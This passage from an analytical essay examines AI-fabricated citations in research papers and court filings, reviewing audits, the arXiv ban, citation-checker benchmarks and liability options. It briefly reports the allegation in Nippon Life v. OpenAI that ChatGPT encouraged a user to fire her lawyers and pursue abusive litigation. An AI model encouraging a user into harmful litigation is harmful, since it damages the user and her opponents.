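A second large study found the same upward trend. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Yin's team found a higher rate. In every collection they studied, the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference had risen by at least two percentage points, so at least one paper in 50 had one, about nine times the *Lancet* figure for 2025. Stricter rules for calling a reference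 fabricated could explain part of the gap.

These studies make it more likely that the growth in court cases reflects a real rise in unchecked AI output, and not just better detection. But a real rise alone is hard to reconcile with how much court cases grew. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose about sixfold, while US entries involving lawyers in the Charlotin database rose about fiftyfold. If fabrication in lawyers' filings had also risen sixfold, better detection and recording would have to account for a further eightfold increase. Fabrication in lawyers' filings may, however, have risen by a quite different amount.

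### From 17% to 0.14%

This kind of measurement can be badly wrong without a baseline. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects an audit of 50 survey papers (papers that summarise other research) about language models. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of their citations did not lead to a source. After a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data. The November version reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

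Most of the 17% came from errors by the software. It read citations from PDF files, where the spaces between words sometimes disappear. When a paper's permanent identifier ran into the web address after it, the program looked up the two as one identifier, found no match and recorded a hallucination. It also treated scraps of tables as references. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated, and it missed all 13 actual fabrications, nine of them in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

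For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' original source files and reviewed 326 doubtful cases one by one. Nine of the 13 fabrications mix real and invented details, such as a real system's name with the wrong authors and conference. Most have titles close enough to a real one that the automated check rated them a partial match. Yin's title search might accept some references like these and so undercount fabrications.

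Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. Without those two, the rate would be about 0.02%, so İlter's margin of error (0.08% to 0.25%) is probably too narrow. İlter also used an AI assistant to prepare the verdicts, and no second person checked them independently.

The correction undermines Yin's estimates less than one might expect, because subtracting the baseline removes errors that stay constant, and software that garbles PDFs in 2025 presumably garbled them in 2021 too. İlter's first audit covered only a few months of recent papers, so it had no baseline to subtract. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove errors that grow over time, which is why the hand check of unmatched references is so important.

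### A hundred fabrications at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is a leading AI conference, so its authors ought to know that language models fabricate information. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) describes a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025. Their company, GPTZero, sells a citation checker, so it benefits from finding a problem. The software flagged citations it could not find online, and people then reviewed them. The published list has 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of the papers scanned.

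Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, but they missed even a citation whose author was "Firstname Lastname". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One research team told GPTZero that it had made a mistake in generating its reference, and supplied the real one it had meant to cite.

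Of the 53 papers, 49 had one or two fabricated citations, three had four to six, and one had 13. Ansari infers from this that most authors used AI only to polish or fill gaps, while a few relied on it heavily. That is speculative, because an author could let a chatbot write an entire paper and still have only one fabricated citation.

As with malpractice claims against doctors, removing the worst offenders would probably solve only part of the problem. The four worst NeurIPS papers contained at most 31 of the 100 fabricated references, and Yin's team found that most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of references matched nothing. İlter's fabrications were much more concentrated, but numbered only 13. On balance, the evidence suggests penalties would have to influence many authors who each fabricate one or two references.

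### What authors now risk

Conferences acted first. ICLR, another leading AI conference, announced that it would reject 2026 submissions that used language models extensively without disclosing it, and named hallucinated references as a common result of careless use. It also hired GPTZero to check future submissions, according to Fortune (2026). According to GPTZero, NeurIPS treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. There was debate over whether it should use that power on papers already presented. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) sets out the options, which included retracting the 53 papers or letting the authors correct them.

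ACL, the main conference on language processing, went further in 2026. During final checks, it rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted because they cited literature that did not exist. Software flagged the citations, and experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist. ACL said it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the reference. Like Florida's new court rule, this policy does not allow the defense that the author's checking was reasonable.

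The best-known penalty is arXiv's. According to Economist Writing Every Day, the moderator Thomas Dietterich announced on May 14, 2026 that every listed author of a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody had properly checked the AI output would be banned from making new submissions for one year. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and comments that the model left in the text. FlowingData (2026) quotes Dietterich as saying that authors are responsible for everything in a paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The Next Web reports that one violation is enough for a ban, but a section chair has to confirm the decision and authors can appeal.

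According to the announcement, authors would also need a reputable venue to accept their papers before they could post them on arXiv after their ban. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and only some have to submit peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers. If a paper came from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the group identify and punish the person responsible.

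In fields where nearly everyone posts on arXiv, losing access for a year could hurt more than a $3,000 fine. Banning every author also gives co-authors a reason to check one another's references, much as fining everyone who signed a brief does for lawyers. But newcomers have less to lose if they were not planning another paper, and they are more likely to cite hallucinated sources.

Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. If affected papers averaged two hallucinated references each, the 3,353 estimated for August 2025 would have required arXiv to investigate nearly 1,700 papers that month. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and reader complaints, but does not seem to have published how many authors it has suspended.

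Journals can reject a paper with fabricated references, or correct or retract it after publication. There is little evidence on what their rules achieve. According to the title of a 2026 article by He and Bu, which Yin's team cites, journals' AI policies have not stopped the rapid growth of AI-assisted writing. That is discouraging about limits on AI use, but an author can use AI and still check every reference.

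### Did the arXiv ban change anything?

No published study seems to have measured fabricated references on arXiv since the ban. Yin's data end nine months before the ban. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that the number of verified hallucinated references at a computing education conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, but its data date from April 1, six weeks before arXiv announced the ban.

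Yin's method could be repeated on arXiv papers month by month. At the August 2025 rate, one month contains some 860,000 usable references, so a fall of a quarter in fabricated references would clearly exceed chance variation. Its cause would be harder to identify, since arXiv has changed several other rules. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv stopped accepting review and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one. In October it limited each researcher to two submissions a month. Submissions still reached 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

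The cleanest period to study is therefore mid-May to the end of September 2026. Researchers could compare it with the months just before and with a preprint server that had no such ban. They would also need the papers that arXiv rejected, because stricter screening could improve the references in accepted papers even if authors were no more careful. arXiv has supplied rejected papers before, and Yin's team analysed 30,981 of them.

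Better tools could also make invented references rarer. Naser (*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 2026) asked ten models for references and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% did not match any real work. Tay, a librarian, found that specialised academic search tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers, though they can still cite a paper for a claim it doesn't support. This suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If authors had only switched tools, invented references would become rarer but misused ones would not. If fear of a ban had made authors open the works they cite, both should become rarer, at least somewhat.

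### Applying the method to court filings

Yin's team thinks hallucinations are probably more common in legal filings than in science and harder to detect. They did not measure either, and the claim about detection seems doubtful for invented cases, because lawyers have indexed court decisions for well over a century and an opponent has a reason to look up the cases cited. A researcher's main difficulty is getting access to the filings and the indexes.

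An audit would take a random sample of lawyers' briefs from each month since about 2019 and look up every citation in a database of decisions. The share of unmatched citations in briefs from before November 2022 would be the baseline for typing errors and cases missing from the database, and the excess over that baseline in later briefs would estimate the share of fabricated authorities. Unlike the count of court decisions, this estimate would not depend on anybody noticing the error.

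An audit would also show how many cases the database misses. In the earlier notation, an audit estimates $F \times a \times h \times u$, the number of filings with an unchecked fabrication. Dividing the number of recorded cases, $C$, by this estimate gives $p \times w$, the chance that a fabrication is noticed and recorded. If an audit estimated 4,000 such filings in a year and the database listed 200, that chance would be 5%.

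Cost is the first obstacle. The federal courts' online system, PACER, has long charged 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. The 43,000 briefs needed to test a standing order could cost up to about $130,000, unless the courts waived the fees. Free archives hold many filings, but mostly ones that somebody chose to buy, so they are not a random sample. State courts have no common system.

Free case databases are also incomplete, especially for unpublished decisions. Lawyers often cite these by a Westlaw or Lexis number, which a researcher may be unable to look up without a subscription. The resulting error would be a problem if it changed over time, though even a large constant error would be tolerable. If 5% of citations matched nothing before ChatGPT, and lawyers then began to cite slightly more unpublished decisions, the unmatched share could easily reach 5.4% without any hallucinations.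 That increase would be as large as the whole effect on arXiv. The audit would have to compare citations of the same kind, for example by estimating the excess separately for each series of reports.

A volume and page number identify a published decision more precisely than a title identifies a paper, but the program must also compare the parties' names. The citation for *Varghese*, for example, leads to a real decision with a different name. Comparing names is difficult because lawyers abbreviate them in many ways and they can change on appeal. Briefs also repeat citations in shortened forms that the program has to link to the full one. Most briefs are available only as PDFs, the format that caused errors in İlter's first audit.

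A sensible first attempt would cover only published federal decisions, where the databases are most complete, and have people check every citation without a match. It would miss invented unpublished cases, false quotations, and real cases that do not support the argument, so its estimate would be a minimum.

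## Checking before filing compared with punishment afterwards

Looking up the authorities cited in old briefs could show how many fabricated ones the courts missed. The same check could run on the day a brief is filed, when the lawyer can still correct it. Economists have studied in general terms when it is better to make people pay for harm and when it is better to supervise them before any harm occurs.

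### Shavell's four conditions

The standard answer comes from Steven Shavell, whose model of how much care people take appeared earlier. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1984, named four things that decide the matter:

- **Knowledge.** Liability lets people choose their own precautions, so it works well if they understand the risk better than a public authority does.
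- **Ability to pay.** People who could never pay for the harm have little reason to fear a judgment.
- **Escape.** The same is true of people who expect that nobody will bring a claim.
- **Running costs.** A liability system costs money mainly after something has gone wrong, while a regulator also has to supervise everyone who is careful.

The four conditions point in different directions for the people and companies behind an unchecked brief.

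| | Knowledge of the risk | Ability to pay | Chance of escaping | Cost of checking in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Knows whether anyone opened the cases, but often not how often the tool fails | Usually enough for a fine or an ordinary fee award | High if the opponent does not look | Low for invented cases, high for misused ones |
| Pro se litigant | May not know that chatbots invent cases | Often very little | High, since judges are often lenient | The same, but the litigant may have no database |
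| Law firm | Can see patterns across many briefs | Good | Judges have spared firms with sensible policies | Low per brief, because one system serves everyone |
| AI vendor | Can measure its model's error rate, but does not know what users will file | Very good | Very high so far | A regulator would have few products to test, but they change often |

Liability is a reasonable way to deter lawyers, although many escape it. It works poorly for pro se litigants, because a fine they can't pay deters them little and many don't know what to check. Checking filings before the court accepts them is therefore most useful for this group.

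Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither regulation beforehand nor liability afterwards is necessarily better, and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack information, and people who cause harm sometimes escape liability or cannot pay, so each system makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Which checks are worth running in advance therefore depends on how well they work.

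### What citation checkers find

*Who Checks the Citations?* provides the best test so far. The researchers took 1,000 passages from 245 federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of what a case had decided, written by language models for an earlier study. They checked these statements against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The benchmark's 1,300 entries contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are wrong in one of five ways.

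The table gives the share of each kind of error that two systems found in the 390 entries set aside for testing. One is GPT-5, running in a program the researchers built that lets it search the web, read opinions and look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. The other is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running the Opus 4.8 model.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
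|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented a series of reports, a volume and a page | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Paired a real citation with another case's name, or the reverse | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Pointed to an earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated case | Changed what the case decided, or used a model's wrong account of it | 83.2% | 66.4% |

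GPT-5 found more errors of every kind than Claude Code, but it also raised many more false alarms. About 59% of its alarms were wrong, compared with 24% of Claude Code's.

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent citations slightly overstates its ability to catch chatbot inventions, because the researchers used series of reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, while chatbots usually invent a case in a real series. But GPT-5 also caught every wrong case name, and that test covers inventions like *Varghese*, whose citation leads to a different decision.

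Every system failed at detecting wrong page numbers, largely because it lacked data. About a fifth of the decisions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and page numbers often appear only in commercial databases. GPT-5 also ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the passages, although half of the passages had no more than two citations. It often repeated failed searches instead of treating the case as nonexistent. Newer models may waste fewer steps, but a full brief is far longer than these passages.

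The software found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made without AI, such as "Gieg v. DRR" for "Gieg v. DDR". Finding these mistakes is useful to a lawyer before filing, but a court that runs the same check will have to distinguish them from fabrications.

### Real cases that do not support the argument

A case either exists or does not, regardless of the brief that cites it, but whether it supports the argument depends on what the brief claims and often on the facts of the dispute.

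In an example from *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and does set a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Software that looks up the citation will pass the answer, and so will software that compares the cited sentence with the rule, unless it also checks who the parties are.

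Taranukhin and Shwartz list several other errors that looking up a citation does not catch. A brief can present a dissent as the law, or rely on a rule that a court has since overturned or that comes from another state. It can also apply a correct rule at the wrong stage of a lawsuit. Finding these errors requires legal knowledge and reading more than the cited page.

A case may also support only a narrower claim than the one in the brief, or support the brief's claim only by inference, and lawyers routinely argue about such differences. A senior expert reviewed 40 of the benchmark's labels for misstated cases and agreed with 95% of them. But language models had produced most of the misstatements and the researchers had planted the rest, and real disputes between lawyers about a precedent are probably less clear-cut.

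### How many false alarms a court would get

A checker that does well on a benchmark can still produce mostly false alarms in a real court, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations are wrong and real briefs presumably contain far fewer errors. If $b$ is the share of citations that are fabricated, $s$ the share of those that the software flags, and $f$ the share of real citations that it flags by mistake, then

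$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Suppose a court receives 10,000 briefs a year with 20 case citations each, and 1% of the briefs cite one fabricated case. These numbers are invented. Then 100 of the 200,000 citations are to fabricated cases, so $b$ is 0.05%.

The benchmark gives rough values for the other two numbers. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The systems wrongly flagged between 10.9% and 65.9% of such citations in the test. If these errors were the only false alarms, a court would get the following results.

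| System | Fabrications flagged | Real cases flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 94 | 2,200 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 13,200 | 0.8% |

Even with Claude Code, about one in five honest briefs would be flagged if the missing cases were spread evenly. A court therefore could not automatically reject flagged briefs, let alone treat a flag as evidence of misconduct.

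However, a clerk with a Westlaw subscription could check the alarms. If each check took three minutes, Claude Code's 2,300 alarms would take about 114 hours a year, or three weeks of one person's time. A more complete database would help more than a better model. If the database were missing only 1% of real citations instead of 10%, 30% of the alarms would be correct.

A full check of quotations, page numbers and holdings would take much more work. The benchmark's totals imply that Claude Code raised very roughly six false alarms for every 100 correct citations. At that rate, it would raise 12,000 in these briefs. Clearing each one means reading part of a case. At 15 minutes each, this would take 3,000 hours, more than a full-time clerk works in a year, and the software would still miss about a third of the misstated cases.

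### Filing a copy of every cited case

Ryan Walter's proposal in the National Law Review would avoid most of these false alarms by requiring lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would compare the copies with the brief's table of authorities and reject the brief if any case was missing. Walter answers the objection that this would burden lawyers by noting that they have to check their citations anyway and can download each case as they read it.

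The proposal would make invented cases more likely to be caught, and it would catch them before the opponent or the judge had spent any time on them. It might also lead some lawyers to read more of the decisions they cite, since they would already have downloaded them. For a pro se litigant who has never heard of hallucination, a rejected filing would be a milder lesson than a fine.

Walter is wrong that a hallucinated case has no text to submit. The lawyers in *Mata* attached excerpts of decisions that ChatGPT had written for them, and a program that only matches names and citations would have accepted them. Few careless lawyers would knowingly forge a decision, and one who did could hardly plead an honest mistake. But as lawyers hand whole tasks to AI agents, an agent could write the brief and assemble the folder without anyone opening either. The court would then have to compare the copies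 with an independent database, which brings back the problem of cases missing from the database.

The folders would also be large, since the briefs collected for the benchmark averaged about 87 citations each. The court could reduce the burden by having its software look up every citation first and requiring a copy only when the software found nothing. In the example above, that would mean about two copies per brief instead of 20.

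Neither version checks whether a real case supports the argument. Lawyers might treat an accepted filing as a verified one, much as the doctors in the automation-bias experiment trusted ChatGPT's advice.

Access to case law limits what courts can fairly ask of people without lawyers. Commercial databases charge up to $100 for a search, according to *Who Checks the Citations?*, and the free American ones are incomplete. Canada has CanLII, a free public database with nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a tribunal there could say that checking a citation takes only "a simple search". The paper warns that if American courts merely keep raising sanctions, people without lawyers may stop using AI altogether.

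### A duty to check the other side's citations

Courts have started to expect opposing lawyers to catch fabrications, and some penalise those who don't. The refusal to award fees in *Noland* was an early example, and ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several later ones. In November 2025, a Minneapolis court in *Nuvola v. Wright* found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's non-existent cases. It did not sanction him but said lawyers must do a basic check of the other side's citations.

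A California appeal court went further in March 2026, in a dispute between former partners over visits to a pet dog. Leslie Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Joan Pablo Torres Campos's lawyer did not notice that they were fake and cited both in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. Torres appealed, and the appeal court agreed that relying on the fake cases was an error. But it held that he had forfeited the right to raise it because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

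Besides making detection more likely, such rulings may correct lawyers' weak incentive to expose an opponent's fake citations. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that people sue for what they can recover, while society benefits from the deterrence. A lawyer who is winning anyway gains little from exposing a fake citation, even if the exposure would make other lawyers more careful.

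The cost of finding fabrications falls on people who did nothing wrong. If an existence check costs $100, as in one row of the worked example, opponents would spend $1 million checking the example's 10,000 briefs to find 100 fabrications. The extra cost is lower in practice because good lawyers read their opponents' main cases anyway, but a single check by the court would avoid much duplicated work. Mills, a federal judge in Mississippi whom Rodriguez quotes, calls this a "creation-response imbalance" because one side can produce a fake brief with a click, and everyone else has to work out which parts are true.

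Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that it is "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own papers are accurate. His concern seems right for fines. Refusing to pay a lawyer for work that missed the fakes is easier to defend, although in the dog case the client lost an argument because of the lawyer's mistake.

The duty also does nothing when the opponent has no lawyer or database. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia judge refused to reopen a divorce and signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on non-existent cases. The problem came out on appeal, and the appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500. By then the wife had lost once on the basis of made-up law. A later fine cannot fully repair such harm, which is a good reason to catch fabrications before a judge reads them.

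### Rodriguez's amendments to Rule 11

Rodriguez would keep punishment after filing but make it more certain. The proposed amendments would apply the same objective standard whether the judge or the opponent starts the sanctions process, so a careless lawyer like the one in *Cohen* could no longer avoid sanctions by showing good faith. They would also remove the 21-day safe harbor for hallucinated material and give judges more freedom to compensate opponents. Rodriguez also wants official guidance that a reasonable inquiry means confirming that each authority exists and supports the point, and reviewing any argument that AI has written.

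The objective standard seems the easiest change to justify, because it puts no legitimate argument at risk when the citation is false. It would matter most in the Second Circuit, but it would also change the law in the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, which require more than unreasonable conduct when a judge starts the sanctions process.

In the earlier extension of the worked example, the safe harbor let half of the detected lawyers withdraw without loss, which doubled the loss the others had to face before checking was worthwhile. Ending the safe harbor would restore the lower figure. But opponents want bad briefs withdrawn quickly, and lawyers who can no longer avoid a sanction by withdrawing may defend them for longer. Judges could get most of both benefits by making a lawyer who withdraws promptly pay the opponent's costs and nothing more.

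Rodriguez also argues that the safe harbor creates an ethical problem, because an opponent who finds fake cases has to stay silent for 21 days and may then wonder whether professional rules still require a report. This somewhat overstates the problem. The safe harbor delays a motion for sanctions, but a lawyer can still tell the judge in a reply brief that the cases cannot be found, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*.

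The proposed guidance would also bar lawyers from delegating their Rule 11 duties to another person or to technology. If that means every signer must personally check every citation, four signers would do the same work four times. Requiring one named lawyer to open each cited case would probably prevent nearly as many errors with a quarter of the work. The guidance should state that lawyers may use a citation checker as long as they don't rely on it alone. Otherwise, it could discourage them from using a tool that catches nearly every invented case.

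### Making firms and insurers pay

According to Shavell, making an employer pay is one of the standard remedies when people can't cover the harm they cause, provided the employer has some control over them. Supervising partners and firms have that control over associates because they set deadlines and decide whether anybody reviews a brief before it is filed. Rule 11 already lets judges hold firms responsible, and in *Mattox* the court made the plaintiff's law firms, rather than the individual lawyer, reimburse the defence's fees and costs.

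When judges spare a firm because it had a reasonable policy, they apply something like a negligence standard. This rewards having a policy more than enforcing it, as with Butler Snow and Gordon Rees. Under strict liability, the firm would pay for every fabricated authority regardless of its policy, and would have to find out for itself which controls work.

Shavell also points out that a negligence rule does not limit how often people do something risky, as long as they take due care each time. A firm whose policy meets that standard can double its AI-drafted briefs without expecting to pay more for the errors it misses. A strictly liable firm would have to count those errors as a cost of the extra briefs.

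Suppose that a firm files 1,000 briefs a year, that ten contain a fabrication despite the lawyers' own checks, and that courts notice three of these and award the opponents $20,000 each time. A checking system that costs $30,000 a year and stops 90% of the fabrications would save the firm $54,000 in fee awards. If judges spare the firm these awards because of its policy, the system would spare it only embarrassment, and the firm may well decide not to buy it. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that the firm should always pay the opponent's costs, while discipline should depend on who was at fault.

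Solo lawyers have no firm to supervise them, but many have an insurer. In Shavell's account, insurance preserves the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. This is hard to do with surgeons but would be easier with citations, because checking software can keep a log. An insurer could offer a discount to lawyers who run the software on every brief, or refuse to cover those who don't.

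Insurers currently have little reason to require checks before filing. Malpractice policies typically exclude fines and sanctions, and clients rarely have a good claim over a fake citation, so the insurer seldom pays when a fake citation is discovered. Extending cover to fee awards would give insurers a financial reason to prevent fake citations, but it would also weaken the lawyer's incentive to do so. A large deductible would leave the lawyer with part of the loss.

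### Suing the vendor

Holding AI vendors liable seems attractive because they know their models' error rates, can pay, and can protect all of a product's users with one improvement. But American courts have barely considered whether a vendor is liable for what its chatbot writes in a legal filing. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes one of the first cases on the question, brought by an opponent of a pro se litigant.

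Nippon Life's American insurance company sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court in early 2026. It alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. When her lawyer told her that she couldn't, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". The insurer claims that ChatGPT's answer was yes, and that she fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to bring two lawsuits with over 60 filings, at least one of which had a fabricated citation. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) makes all its allegations, except those about its own actions, "upon information and belief".

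The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that complaints should go to the people who misuse ChatGPT. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* recounts its argument that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help.

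Much of the argument is about intent. OpenAI argues that a program that predicts words cannot knowingly induce anyone to break an agreement. Nippon Life replies that the company that trained and sells the tool is responsible for it, and alleges that OpenAI knew of the chats through its own monitoring. Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's report on a security incident, which described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending on October 9, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion seems to have been reported since.

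A win for Nippon Life would not necessarily make vendors pay for fabricated citations. Its claims concern the whole campaign of litigation and could have been brought even if every citation had been genuine. The unauthorised-practice claim is also a poor fit for cases where a lawyer used the AI, because a licensed lawyer who signs the brief is the one practising law.

Broad vendor liability could have serious side effects. A company that faced a claim for every bad filing might stop its chatbot from answering legal questions, which would hurt tenants and debtors who can't afford a lawyer much more than it would hurt law firms. Lawyers might also check less if they could make the vendor pay for their mistakes. A narrower duty, such as looking up each case before displaying it or marking cases that can't be found, would avoid most of these problems. It would resemble safety regulation more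 than liability, and someone would have to keep its requirements up to date.

### The case for personal liability

Personal liability has advantages over all of these alternatives. It needs no new agency, since judges and opposing lawyers already read the briefs. It also applies to any tool, because Rule 11 makes a lawyer responsible for a brief whether a chatbot, an AI agent or an associate wrote it. A rule about "generative AI", by contrast, needs a definition that may soon be out of date.

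Punishment afterwards can also compensate the people who did the extra work. Rodriguez notes that a judge approved payment for about 253 hours of lawyers' time because of fabricated citations in a Puerto Rican soccer case. A check at filing might have prevented much of that expense, but it doesn't compensate anyone when an error gets through. Because lawyers and firms have to pay, they also have a reason to buy better checkers and demand more reliable research tools from vendors, and no official has to choose the product.

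Shavell (2012) argues that a negligence rule costs less to enforce than regulation because courts examine conduct only after harm has occurred, and that each examination can also be more detailed. The same reasoning supports punishing misused cases afterwards. If lawyers misused a case in 100 of the 10,000 briefs, opponents noticed 30, and each dispute took everyone involved a combined 20 hours, punishment afterwards would take 600 hours. The full check at filing would take 3,000 hours, most of them spent on lawyers who had described their cases correctly.

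For invented cases, by contrast, checking before filing takes less work than punishment afterwards. Thirty disputes would again take 600 hours, while checking at filing that every case exists would take a clerk about 114 hours and catch most of the 70 fabrications that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Software has made this check so quick that liability loses its usual advantage of taking less work. Courts that adopt the check should still say plainly that passing it is no defence, because only the lawyer can be expected to have read the cases.
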